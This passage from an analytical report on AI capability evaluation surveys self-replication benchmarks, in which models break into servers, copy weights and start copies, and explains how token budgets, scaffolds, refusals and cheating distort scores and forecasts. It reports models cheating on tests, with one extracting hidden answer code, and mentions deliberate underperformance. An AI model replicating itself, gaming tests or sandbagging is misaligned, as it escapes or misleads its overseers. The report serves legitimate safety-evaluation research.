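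Milestones showed progress that results on whole tasks did not show. *Gemini* (2023) reported that agents built on Google's Gemini 1.0 models were not close to succeeding at most self-replication tasks. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) then reported that a newer model with 27 billion parameters passed more of DeepMind's milestones than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but could not complete even the easiest task.

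### RepliBench and the trend to 2025

In April 2025 the AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a larger set of component tests. Black, Stickland and colleagues divided self-replication into four areas: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up a copy, and keeping that copy running for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five frontier models.

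Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest variants, it reached that level in 9 families. This is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds on only 6.7% of independent attempts meets it. If a task required four components in sequence, each with a 6.7% success rate, the model would complete all four 0.002% of the time with one attempt at each, and 6% of the time with ten attempts at each.

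Models could already rent servers from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and extract weights protected by simple security. They struggled with stronger protections and with setting up a copy that would keep running reliably. They failed completely at a simulation of the identity check that financial services run on new customers. In its *RepliBench* announcement, the AI Security Institute predicted that scores on this check would rise substantially, because developers had released better image generators since the tests. Products built for other purposes could therefore remove an obstacle to self-replication.

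According to the announcement, a model probably cannot replicate on its own unless it can do all the component tasks, and even then it might fail.

The best score on the AI Security Institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% between early 2023 and summer 2025. That score is an average over 11 of these 20 families, and results differ widely between the four areas. The institute reports that the best scores in the third quarter of 2025 were 80% for obtaining weights, 84% for obtaining computing power, 46% for setting up a copy and 70% for keeping access to the machine. It adds that the tasks are simplified, and that a model in the real world would have to complete several such actions in sequence without anyone noticing.

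### Copying to a machine the model can already use

Months before RepliBench, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that models could complete the whole self-replication process. They told two freely downloadable models to replicate themselves on the local device. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate, working copy of both the model and its agent software. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in 5 of 10. If the two models were equally good, Qwen would still lead by at least this much about 7% of the time. Neither model ever refused, but Llama failed to find a way to replicate in three of its trials.

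The group then tested many more models on a harder task, described in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Each model had to log in to a service to obtain a separate container, a walled-off part of a server that behaves like its own machine. The researchers supplied the login details but left the model to find and install some of the necessary software. Eleven of 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, including one with about 14 billion parameters. The highest reported success rate was 70%. Qwen2.5-72B was among the 32, so its rate apparently fell from 90% to 70% or less when it had to use a separate container, though ten trials are too few to be sure.

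Only systems whose language model scored above 39 on LiveBench, a general benchmark, succeeded, and the researchers describe the ability as emerging past that threshold. The change looks sharp partly because a system counts as capable after a single success, so luck could affect how it is classified. A system with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten trials, and one with a rate of 20% has an 11% chance of never succeeding. The average number of milestones completed also rose with general ability. For example, it was 32% higher for Llama 3.3-70B than for Llama 3.1-70B.

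*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria et al., 2025) tested much smaller tasks. The five tasks ranged from copying a file within a folder to copying the agent's program to a neighbouring container, and eight models completed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations. The containers had about a gigabyte of disk space, which is enough for the agent's program but not for a frontier model's weights.

More capable models did not consistently do better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 passed two. The benchmark's overall score also includes speed, resource use and how easily a monitor could detect the agent. On that score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with two passes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last despite passing all five tasks. The overall score would therefore be a poor measure of how close models are to replicating.

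### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). In the test, each model had to take control of a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a language model and its agent software onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy responded to requests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have no access to their own weights, so they copied an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead of themselves.

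The table shows the share of runs that reached each stage. Like Palisade's headline figures, every column except the last excludes runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Released | Took control of the server | Copied the model files | Started the copy | Copy responded | Copy responded, refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% | 6% |
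| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 91% | 26% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% | 15% |

Refusals make the biggest difference for GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of its 82 runs. Leaving out those runs is reasonable in a test of ability, as long as the model would have done about as well in them as in the others.

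The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 could be luck, since two equally good models would produce a gap that large about 14% of the time. The rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, 65 percentage points in three months, is far too big to be luck. It is also much bigger than general progress would suggest. On METR's average curve, the growth in time horizon between these two models would raise success on tasks of a fixed length by at most about 18 points.

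Open models improved too. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy in 25 runs, but its successor of the same size did in 4 of 31. The best open model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied its own weights and succeeded in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. GPT-5.4 had the same score, but the two results are not directly comparable because the open models handed the copying to a second agent with a fresh context, while the closed models did everything in one session.

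### Why the tests disagree

Models released in mid-2024 already met Pan and colleagues' standard for self-replication. GPT-5 came out more than a year later and is much more capable in general, but it failed all 47 runs in Palisade's test in which it did not refuse. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests supplied and omitted different things.

| Test | What the model received | What counted as success | What the test left out |
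|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues, 2025 | Each component as a separate task | Success on that component | Doing the components in sequence |
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Its own files and a machine to use | A separate, working copy | Money, guarded weights, access to another machine |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Its own files and login details for a container | A separate copy that responded to a greeting | Money, guarded weights, a break-in |
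| Raizada and colleagues, 2025 | A command line in a small container | Five separate small tasks | Copying the weights, money, buying computing power |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | A model to copy and the address of a vulnerable server with suitable processors | A copy that responded to requests | Finding a target, active defences, guarded weights |

The break-in, the most obvious difference between the Fudan and Palisade tests, does not explain GPT-5's failure. GPT-5 took control of the server in 96% of its runs and copied the model files in 43%, but it never managed to start the copy. The Fudan models had an easier installation because their project folder included scripts for starting the model, so the amount of installation work probably matters more here than the break-in.

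Pan and colleagues think OpenAI's and Google's models scored low in the companies' own tests because the companies' scaffolds failed to bring out what the models could do. The Fudan scaffold makes a model write down what is still missing and plan three steps ahead before it acts. That may well have helped, but the companies also used different tasks, some of which involved commercial cloud services or a Bitcoin wallet. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run the same model with the same scaffold on both sets of tasks.

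Researchers can disagree even about how hard a single component is. Setting up a copy was the easy part for Qwen2.5-72B in 2024, but a year later it was the lowest-scoring of the AI Security Institute's four areas. The institute's version is harder, because in one family of tasks the model has to create copies across a network of machines, and the testers check whether a copy can then do the same. In its main test, Palisade counted a run as a success even if the copy could not replicate. It tested longer chains separately, and in one demonstration Qwen3.6-27B produced three successive copies on different machines without human help.

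Developers seem unlikely to adopt a common test for self-replication soon. Air and colleagues note that self-replication results no longer delay releases under OpenAI's safety framework, and that Anthropic has removed the capability from the thresholds that trigger its stronger safeguards. Developers therefore have less reason to agree on how to measure it.

### Whether the weakest component sets the date

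If self-replication needs every component, a model can't complete the whole task more reliably than the component it is worst at. This can matter a lot, as Palisade's eight-milestone test shows. Based on the published counts for each milestone, Opus 4 averaged 5.4 milestones per run, Opus 4.5 averaged 6.7 and Opus 4.6 averaged 7.6. Their success rates were 6%, 16% and 81%, so the success rate rose far more from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, even though the average number of milestones rose less.

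If the steps were equally hard, Opus 4.5's average of 6.7 milestones out of 8 would imply a success rate of about 73%, more than four times its actual rate of 16%. A single milestone, getting the copy to respond, held Opus 4.5 back. It started the copy in 26 runs, but the copy responded in only 6 of them (23%), compared with 29 of 34 (85%) for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.5 had matched Opus 4.6 on that milestone alone, its success rate would have risen to about 60%. Opus 4.6 would have succeeded only about 22% of the time if it had done no better than Opus 4.5 on that milestone.

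So the weakest component largely determined the date here, but evaluators would have had trouble identifying it in advance. Opus 4 reached the last milestone in only four runs and passed it in two, so its results gave no sign that this milestone would be the next obstacle. Opus 4's weakest component was copying the model files, at 23%. GPT-5.4's was starting the copy, at 41%, and every copy that started then responded. The weakest component differed between developers and changed from one model generation to the next. DeepMind's practice of testing each milestone separately would help, because a model that fails early would still get a score for the later milestones.

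The same issue applies to the AI Security Institute's four scores from 2025. Their average is 70%, the lowest is 46%, and their product is 22%. The product would be the success rate for replication as a whole only if each area were a single task, the areas were independent and the same model had achieved all four scores. But each score is an average over several tasks, so 46% could mean that a model always passes about half of them and never passes the rest. If replication required one of the tasks it never passes, the overall success rate would be zero. In spring 2025, the identity check was such a task for any model that needed an account with a financial service, however well it did on the other task families.

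However, a low score on one component does not always prevent self-replication, because the model may be able to retry. A 46% chance of success per attempt becomes an 84% chance of at least one success in three independent attempts. A component remains a barrier for longer when its success rate is close to zero, or when a failed attempt alerts someone who can shut the model down.

People can also supply a missing component. Someone who deliberately releases a self-replicating agent could use an open model, pay for the first server and pass the identity checks in person. For that agent, the hard parts would be finding more machines and keeping control of them. A closed model acting on its own would first have to get its weights past the developer's security. The AI Security Institute's 46% result for setting up a copy is relevant to both cases, but its 80% result for obtaining weights is relevant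 only to the closed model. The two kinds of self-replication could therefore become possible at quite different times.

An estimate based on the weakest tested component will also be too early if an untested component is weaker. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with processors powerful enough to run a copy of the model. Palisade gave every model the address of such a server, so the 81% for Opus 4.6 doesn't measure its ability to find one.

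## How test conditions create or hide jumps

The server address that Palisade supplied is one of many test conditions that can change a score without any change in the model. Changing these conditions between models can produce a jump in scores without a jump in capability, though keeping them fixed can also hide a real jump. Testers can measure the size of these effects by testing the same model under different conditions.

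### Token budgets

The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* estimates time horizons for short cyber tasks at limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. With the higher limit, the 80% horizon rises from about 2 hours to 14 for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for another recent model. At the institute's earlier estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, either increase equals about a year of progress. A tester who raised the limit twentyfold between two models would therefore inadvertently add about a year of apparent progress to the chart. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. With no token limit, the institute cannot calculate horizons because the models hardly ever fail.

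A fixed token limit avoids false jumps, but it understates progress because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months. The low limit affects the longest tasks most, since AISI found that tasks that take a person ten times as long need roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

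A low token limit can also delay a jump. No model has finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network attack, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million, Claude Mythos Preview would have had a completion rate of zero in April 2026, like every model before it. The rate would have jumped only when AISI raised the limit or a later model could finish within it. AISI did stop GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 10 million tokens, so their failures to finish are weak evidence of what they could have done with more, though both were probably too weak to finish anyway.

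Extra tokens do not help every model or every kind of task. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low score, while three later models were still improving at 100 million tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, added only 0.3 points. When METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens, the model's time-horizon estimate barely changed.

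Scores also depend on the rules for submitting answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly. The extra submissions added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they were not. A tester who introduced this feedback along with a new model could mistake the effect of the feedback for an improvement in the model. Feedback is realistic for many attacks, because an attacker can see whether an exploit worked.

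Testers can avoid most of these problems by plotting success against tokens for each model and comparing models at the same budget. If a curve is still rising at the token limit, the score is only a lower bound. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling, so runs at 2, 4 and 8 million tokens could already suggest how much higher the score would be with a larger budget.

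AISI's long runs, at 50 million tokens each, cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but a reliable estimate needs many runs. To choose a token budget, AISI's collaborator Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good choice for estimating what an attack would cost. It may still be too low for testing a dangerous capability, since a well-funded attacker could keep spending after the cost per success starts to rise.

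In 2023 Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that improve models without retraining, such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds, and estimated how much training computation would have produced the same improvement. For most of the techniques, they estimated more than five times as much. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* makes a similar comparison for computation used at run time. It estimates that a developer who trains with a tenth of the computation can make up the difference with about 25 times as much computation at run time. At that rate, AISI's twentyfold increase in tokens would be equivalent to roughly eight times as much training computation. However, the rate varies between tasks and stops applying once extra tokens no longer help.

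### Scaffolds and prompts

METR's critics have argued that its chart misses progress in scaffolds. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes much of the improvement that users noticed in late 2025 to Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, rather than to the models inside them. If that were right, METR's general-purpose scaffolds would have hidden a jump.

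In February 2026, METR compared the time horizons of two models under different scaffolds. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions and carries out the one it rates highest. METR then recalculated the horizons for many random resamples of the data. Claude Code gave a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is nearly a tie. Codex gave a longer horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything it did slightly worse.

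These results are good evidence that METR's scaffolds did not hide a jump on its own tasks. They don't show what happened in ordinary use, where a person can correct the agent as it works. GPT-5 ended many runs in Codex by offering further help, although there was no user. METR also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. If a tester fixes an error like that after testing one model but before testing the next, the improvement between them will look larger than it was.

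Other scaffolds have made a larger difference. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes Leni, an agent system for businesses that scored 11 percentage points higher than its underlying model on a spreadsheet test and about 15 points higher on a test of general assistance. Most of the gain came from the scaffold, specialist models and directing each task to a suitable model. METR compared one working scaffold with another, whereas the Leni study compared a complete system with its underlying model. Adding a good scaffold probably matters much more than replacing one good scaffold with another.

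Changing the prompt can have an equally large effect, as in the step-by-step addition that Bengio and colleagues describe. The chain formula may explain why the improvement could look like a jump, and why the prompt helped only larger models. Adding two ten-digit numbers column by column takes about ten small steps. A model that gets each column right 99% of the time will get the whole sum right 90% of the time, but one with 80% accuracy per column will succeed only 11% of the time. The same prompt could therefore greatly raise one model's score and do little for a slightly weaker one.

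Recent models write out intermediate steps without being told to, so prompting them to do so probably makes less difference now. But if testers gave an older model only the question and let a newer one reason at length, some of the difference between their scores comes from the test method.

Testers can separate the effect of a new model from that of a new scaffold by running the old and new models in both scaffolds. RAND's comparison of hacking by novices in 2025 and by agents in 2026 didn't include the older models in the newer setup or the newer models in the older one, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the models. Testers also need to avoid tuning a scaffold on the test itself. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of development tasks, then runs the model on a separate, larger set.

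### Refusals

A model that refuses a task gets the same zero as a model that cannot do it. If a model refuses a share *r* of attempts and succeeds at a share *q* of the rest, its score is (1 − *r*)*q*. Suppose one model never refuses and succeeds 20% of the time, while its successor could succeed 60% of the time but refuses two thirds of the attempts. Both score 20%, even though the successor is three times as capable by this measure. If the developer then releases a version that no longer refuses, the score jumps to 60% although the model's ability has not changed.

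The simplest remedy for refusals is to try again. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused short cyber tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and that a few retries got past these refusals. Retrying fails if the model refuses every time. Testers of a closed model may then need the developer's help. OpenAI, for example, gave METR access to both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards. Testers can often remove an open model's refusals by training it further.

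Excluding refusals, as Palisade did for its headline figures, is less reliable. A model may refuse the most openly harmful tasks more often, and these may also be the hardest. The remaining attempts would then overstate its ability. Publishing the refusal rate next to the success rate lets readers judge how large the overstatement could be.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect, because the model appears to be trying. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that capable models may hold back on tests, and describes improvements to the automated monitors METR uses to catch this. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested. If models held back more as their dangerous capabilities grew, their scores could stay flat.

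### Cheating and curve fitting

METR's June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on a scoring rule, and METR (2026) published three estimates from the same runs. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in ReAct. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
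|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. If the cheating counted as success, the model's result would be by far the largest jump in the series. METR considered none of the three estimates robust and concluded, partly from other benchmarks, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

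Testers can create a false jump if they count cheating as success, but they can hide ability if they count it as failure, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task without cheating. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. Some cheating may itself be relevant to a dangerous capability, because finding a flaw in the test software is a minor form of hacking, but testers would do better to measure that skill separately.

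The choice of curve has a smaller effect, which grows as models approach the longest tasks in the suite. Until 3 March 2026, METR's method included a penalty that made each model's success curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so the trend looked steeper than it was. When METR removed the penalty, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. At 4.3 months per doubling, a 20% fall equals about six weeks of progress.

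A shallow curve can also come from mistakes on easy tasks. METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores and fitted the curve again. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the scores had improved. A few surprising failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallow, and it stayed shallow for long tasks because there were none over 30 hours to constrain the fit.

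The choice of tasks matters more. Removing the publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons change by no more than 10%. If Opus 4.5's horizon also changed that little, the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was about 1.35-fold on private tasks, compared with more than twofold on the full suite. This step, the largest between neighbouring models in METR's 2025 and 2026 results, would then be slightly smaller than the trend predicts for the time between them. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few machine learning research problems, including one where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Opus 4.6 had improved a great deal at that kind of work, but the full suite made the improvement look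 more general than it was.

Errors in the human times probably exaggerate recent growth as well. METR probably overestimated the lengths of many of its longest tasks, because the highest estimates in noisy data tend to be too high. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40% but would hardly change the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. METR considers the size of this correction very uncertain.

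The definition of a time horizon can change how fast models appear to improve. The usual horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead uses the length at which a model stops being more reliable than people. On METR's data, this horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. It grows faster because people's success also declines with task length. If people's success declines about 72% as steeply as the model's, each doubling of the model's 50% horizon moves the point where the two success curves cross by about 3.6 doublings. If the curves became parallel, they would never cross, so a small improvement in the model could make the horizon infinite. This definition is useful for asking when models will match people, but it exaggerates how abruptly they improve.

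Testers can recalculate the whole series whenever they change their method, and publish the results under several reasonable definitions and curves. When METR did this, most of the alternatives lowered the recent 50% horizons but kept them within the published intervals. A jump that disappears under an equally reasonable curve is weak evidence of a change in the models. Longer tasks would help more than a better curve, because they would show where the strongest models begin to fail.

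### Time between releases

Steady progress produces large differences between models released far enough apart. If time horizons double every *d* months, the time horizons of two models released *g* months apart differ by a factor of 2^(*g*/*d*). The table uses a doubling time of four months, close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's data. The last column uses the success curve from METR's tests to show the later model's success rate on a task that the earlier model completes 30% of the time.

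| Months between models | Later horizon divided by earlier one | Later model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 44% |
| 8 | 4 | 59% |
| 12 | 8 | 72% |

If capability doubles every four months, a developer that releases one model a year would seem to make an eightfold leap each time, while a rival that releases one every four months would seem to progress gradually, although both are improving at the same pace. The size of the leap also depends on that pace, and with a doubling time of seven months, models released a year apart would differ by a factor of only 3.3.

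Gaps in testing have the same effect as gaps between releases. METR does not test every model, and in May 2026 it had no published horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. A reader who sees only METR's chart may therefore mistake two smaller increases for one large one. Testers can reduce this problem by evaluating intermediate checkpoints, as AISI did with Mythos Preview, and by comparing each increase with the increase expected over that time. If horizons double every four months, an eightfold increase is ordinary after a year, but after four months it is four times the expected amount.

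Frequent releases can hide rapid progress. The horizons of models released a month apart differ by only about 19%, far less than the uncertainty in any single horizon estimate. A tester who compared each model only with the one before it might never find a significant improvement, even though the horizon grew eightfold over the year. Safety checks that depend on a model being significantly better than its predecessor therefore need a fixed reference model, such as the last fully assessed one.

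## Trend breaks, forecasts and the size of a jump

It is easy to call a test result surprising or inevitable in hindsight, so the claim should be checked against a range that someone stated in advance or that earlier results imply. The usual method is to fit a line to earlier models' scores, measure how far they scatter around it, and extend the line to the new model's release date. If nearly all earlier models scored within 2 points of the line, a model 1 point above it is ordinary progress and a model 6 points above it is a trend break. The range should widen for later dates because the slope of the line is also uncertain. An error of 2 points a year in the slope shifts the forecast by 1 point after six months and by 4 points after two years.

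### Claude Mythos Preview on a capability index

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview applies this kind of check to general capability. It uses the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI developed to combine many benchmarks into one number. The index treats a model's score on a benchmark as σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

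If α is 1, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, 27% on one that is a unit harder and 88% on one that is two units easier. A model that scores 88% on one benchmark therefore has the same capability as a model that scores 27% on a benchmark three units harder, even if the two models have no benchmark in common. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with those Epoch AI publishes.

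Anthropic plotted the index against time for the models that had raised Anthropic's own top score. It then fitted two straight lines that met at one of the last three models before Mythos Preview, and compared their slopes. Progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 (from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year) with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 (from 15.7 to 67.4) with the bend at Claude Opus 4.6.

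The range is so wide because Mythos Preview is the only model after the later bend, and it came out just two months after Opus 4.6. An error of 3 points in its score would change the slope over those two months by 18 points a year, which is more than the entire earlier slope. Errors of that size are plausible because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. The link function treats a rise from 98% to 99% as equal to a rise from 50% to 67%, so a few lucky answers near the top of a benchmark can change the index a lot.

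The evidence that a break occurred is stronger than the evidence for how steep it was. A straight line through Anthropic's frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Anthropic also refitted the index using only the data available at each earlier release date, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time.

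Anthropic's error bars probably understate the uncertainty. They show how much a score varies when Anthropic refits the index on random subsets of 80% of the benchmarks. These subsets overlap heavily, so they differ less than independent sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, this method gives an interval about half as wide as it should be. In June, Anthropic put Mythos Preview at 158.9, with an interval of 156.2 to 162.8. Doubling the width would lower the bottom of the interval to about 153.5, close to where the old trend line stood in April. The break is probably real, because some of this error would affect neighbouring models equally and cancel out, but a single model could not confirm it.

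### Explanations for the break

Anthropic concluded that human research had produced the gains. The people involved told the company in interviews that the AI models available at the time had not helped much. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. Its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the model could not have sped up its own development. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of progress, since researchers still need computing power to test their ideas.

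In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the result was most likely a fluke or due to an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger. A developer that makes such an increase once may not be able to repeat it every few months. Todd also noted that Anthropic had been behind on the public index and might just have caught up.

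Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* supports the idea that Anthropic was catching up. On the public index, Opus 4.6 scored 156 in February 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 160 in March. Outside estimates that convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale put Mythos Preview roughly on the trend for the whole field. These estimates start from Anthropic's own figures, so they don't independently confirm its score, but they show that a model can break its developer's trend while staying on the industry's.

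### One step up or a faster pace

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line. Because Opus 4.7 belongs to a cheaper series of models, its score showed that whatever had improved Mythos Preview had not yet reached the Opus series, not that the fast progress had ended. Anthropic's May 2026 card compared the models on the same 11 evaluations, and Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3.

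The next two models at the top of the Mythos line provide a better test. The table compares their gains, taken from Anthropic's June and September cards, with the gains each slope predicts. Anthropic recalculates the index for each release, so both scores in a step come from the same version.

| Step | Approximate time | Measured gain | At the old pace | At 28.8 points a year | At 67.4 points a year |
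|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | 2 months | 2.4 | 2.3 to 2.6 | 4.8 | 11.2 |
| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | 3 months | 2.5 | 3.4 to 3.9 | 7.2 | 16.9 |

Both gains are close to what the old pace predicts. The steepest slope would have put Mythos 5.1 at about 176, but it scored 162, and the top of its interval was 169. The intervals are too wide to rule out a modest acceleration. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that raised the trend line without speeding up later progress.

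The date of the break depends on which models an observer follows. Opus 5 scored 162.1 in July, according to Anthropic's model card, and was the first Opus model above the old trend. Someone who tracked only Opus models would have dated the break to July, three months after it appeared in Mythos Preview.

METR estimates that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A single jump of 5.8 points on top of a steady 13.6 points a year would make the average rise over twelve months only 1.4 times as fast, just below the bottom of METR's interval. Such a jump would therefore explain some of the acceleration, but probably not all of it.

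### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) describes a forecast that Cotra, who now works at METR, made on 14 January 2026 of the longest 50% time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The following month, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably. Cotra then thought the forecast had been too low and expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year.

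Most of the error in Cotra's January forecast came from the assumed pace of progress. Cotra started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours and applied the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year. This gives just under 20 hours, which Cotra raised to 24 in case progress had sped up. With the doubling time of 4.3 months that METR published later in January, the same calculation gives about 35 hours. The median forecast would therefore have been too low even if every 2026 model had followed the faster trend exactly.

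The revised forecast may be too high. According to Faisal, models in November could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it is at the upper end of Cotra's January range and well below 100 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but it illustrates the risk of changing a forecast sharply after one high and very uncertain result.

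Cotra also gave a reason why horizons might start to grow faster than exponentially. A project that takes months can be split into pieces for different people, unlike an hour of debugging. If agents could reliably finish 80-hour pieces, and other agents could plan and assign them, the agents together might make progress on projects of almost any size. Measured horizons would then rise sharply without a matching gain in agents' skill at the individual pieces. Cotra did not expect this to work fully, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

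An earlier forecast for agents was slightly too high for the best systems and about 20 points too low for those with simple scaffolds. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) tested six methods on past results from 38 models, then used the trend in chatbot ratings to predict agents' scores. It predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and agents with simple scaffolds would solve 54%. The best published scores at that time were about 81%, and good models in a minimal scaffold solved roughly three quarters. The forecast's largest error was about the scaffold, which mattered much less than the researchers expected.

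Forecasters more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and the public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, but he predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

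These errors are correlated. If overall progress was faster than people assumed, forecasts of mathematics scores, software tasks and revenue would all be too low for the same reason. Ten such misses would show that the assumed pace was wrong, but not that ten capabilities had each jumped.

Performance on a single benchmark is also harder to forecast than an average across many. Lourie and colleagues found a predictable relationship between task performance and pretraining loss on only 18 of 46 tasks. An index built from all 46 could still rise smoothly if the irregular movements partly cancelled out. Accurate forecasts of a broad index are therefore weak evidence that anyone can predict a particular dangerous capability.

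### Wrong about the pace or wrong about a skill

A forecaster can correctly predict the pace of general progress and still be surprised by a particular skill. Anthropic's cyber tests of Mythos Preview and the two Opus models released soon after it show how different surprise about general progress can be from surprise about a particular skill. The table lists the models in order of general capability rather than release date. All results are from tests run without cyber safeguards.

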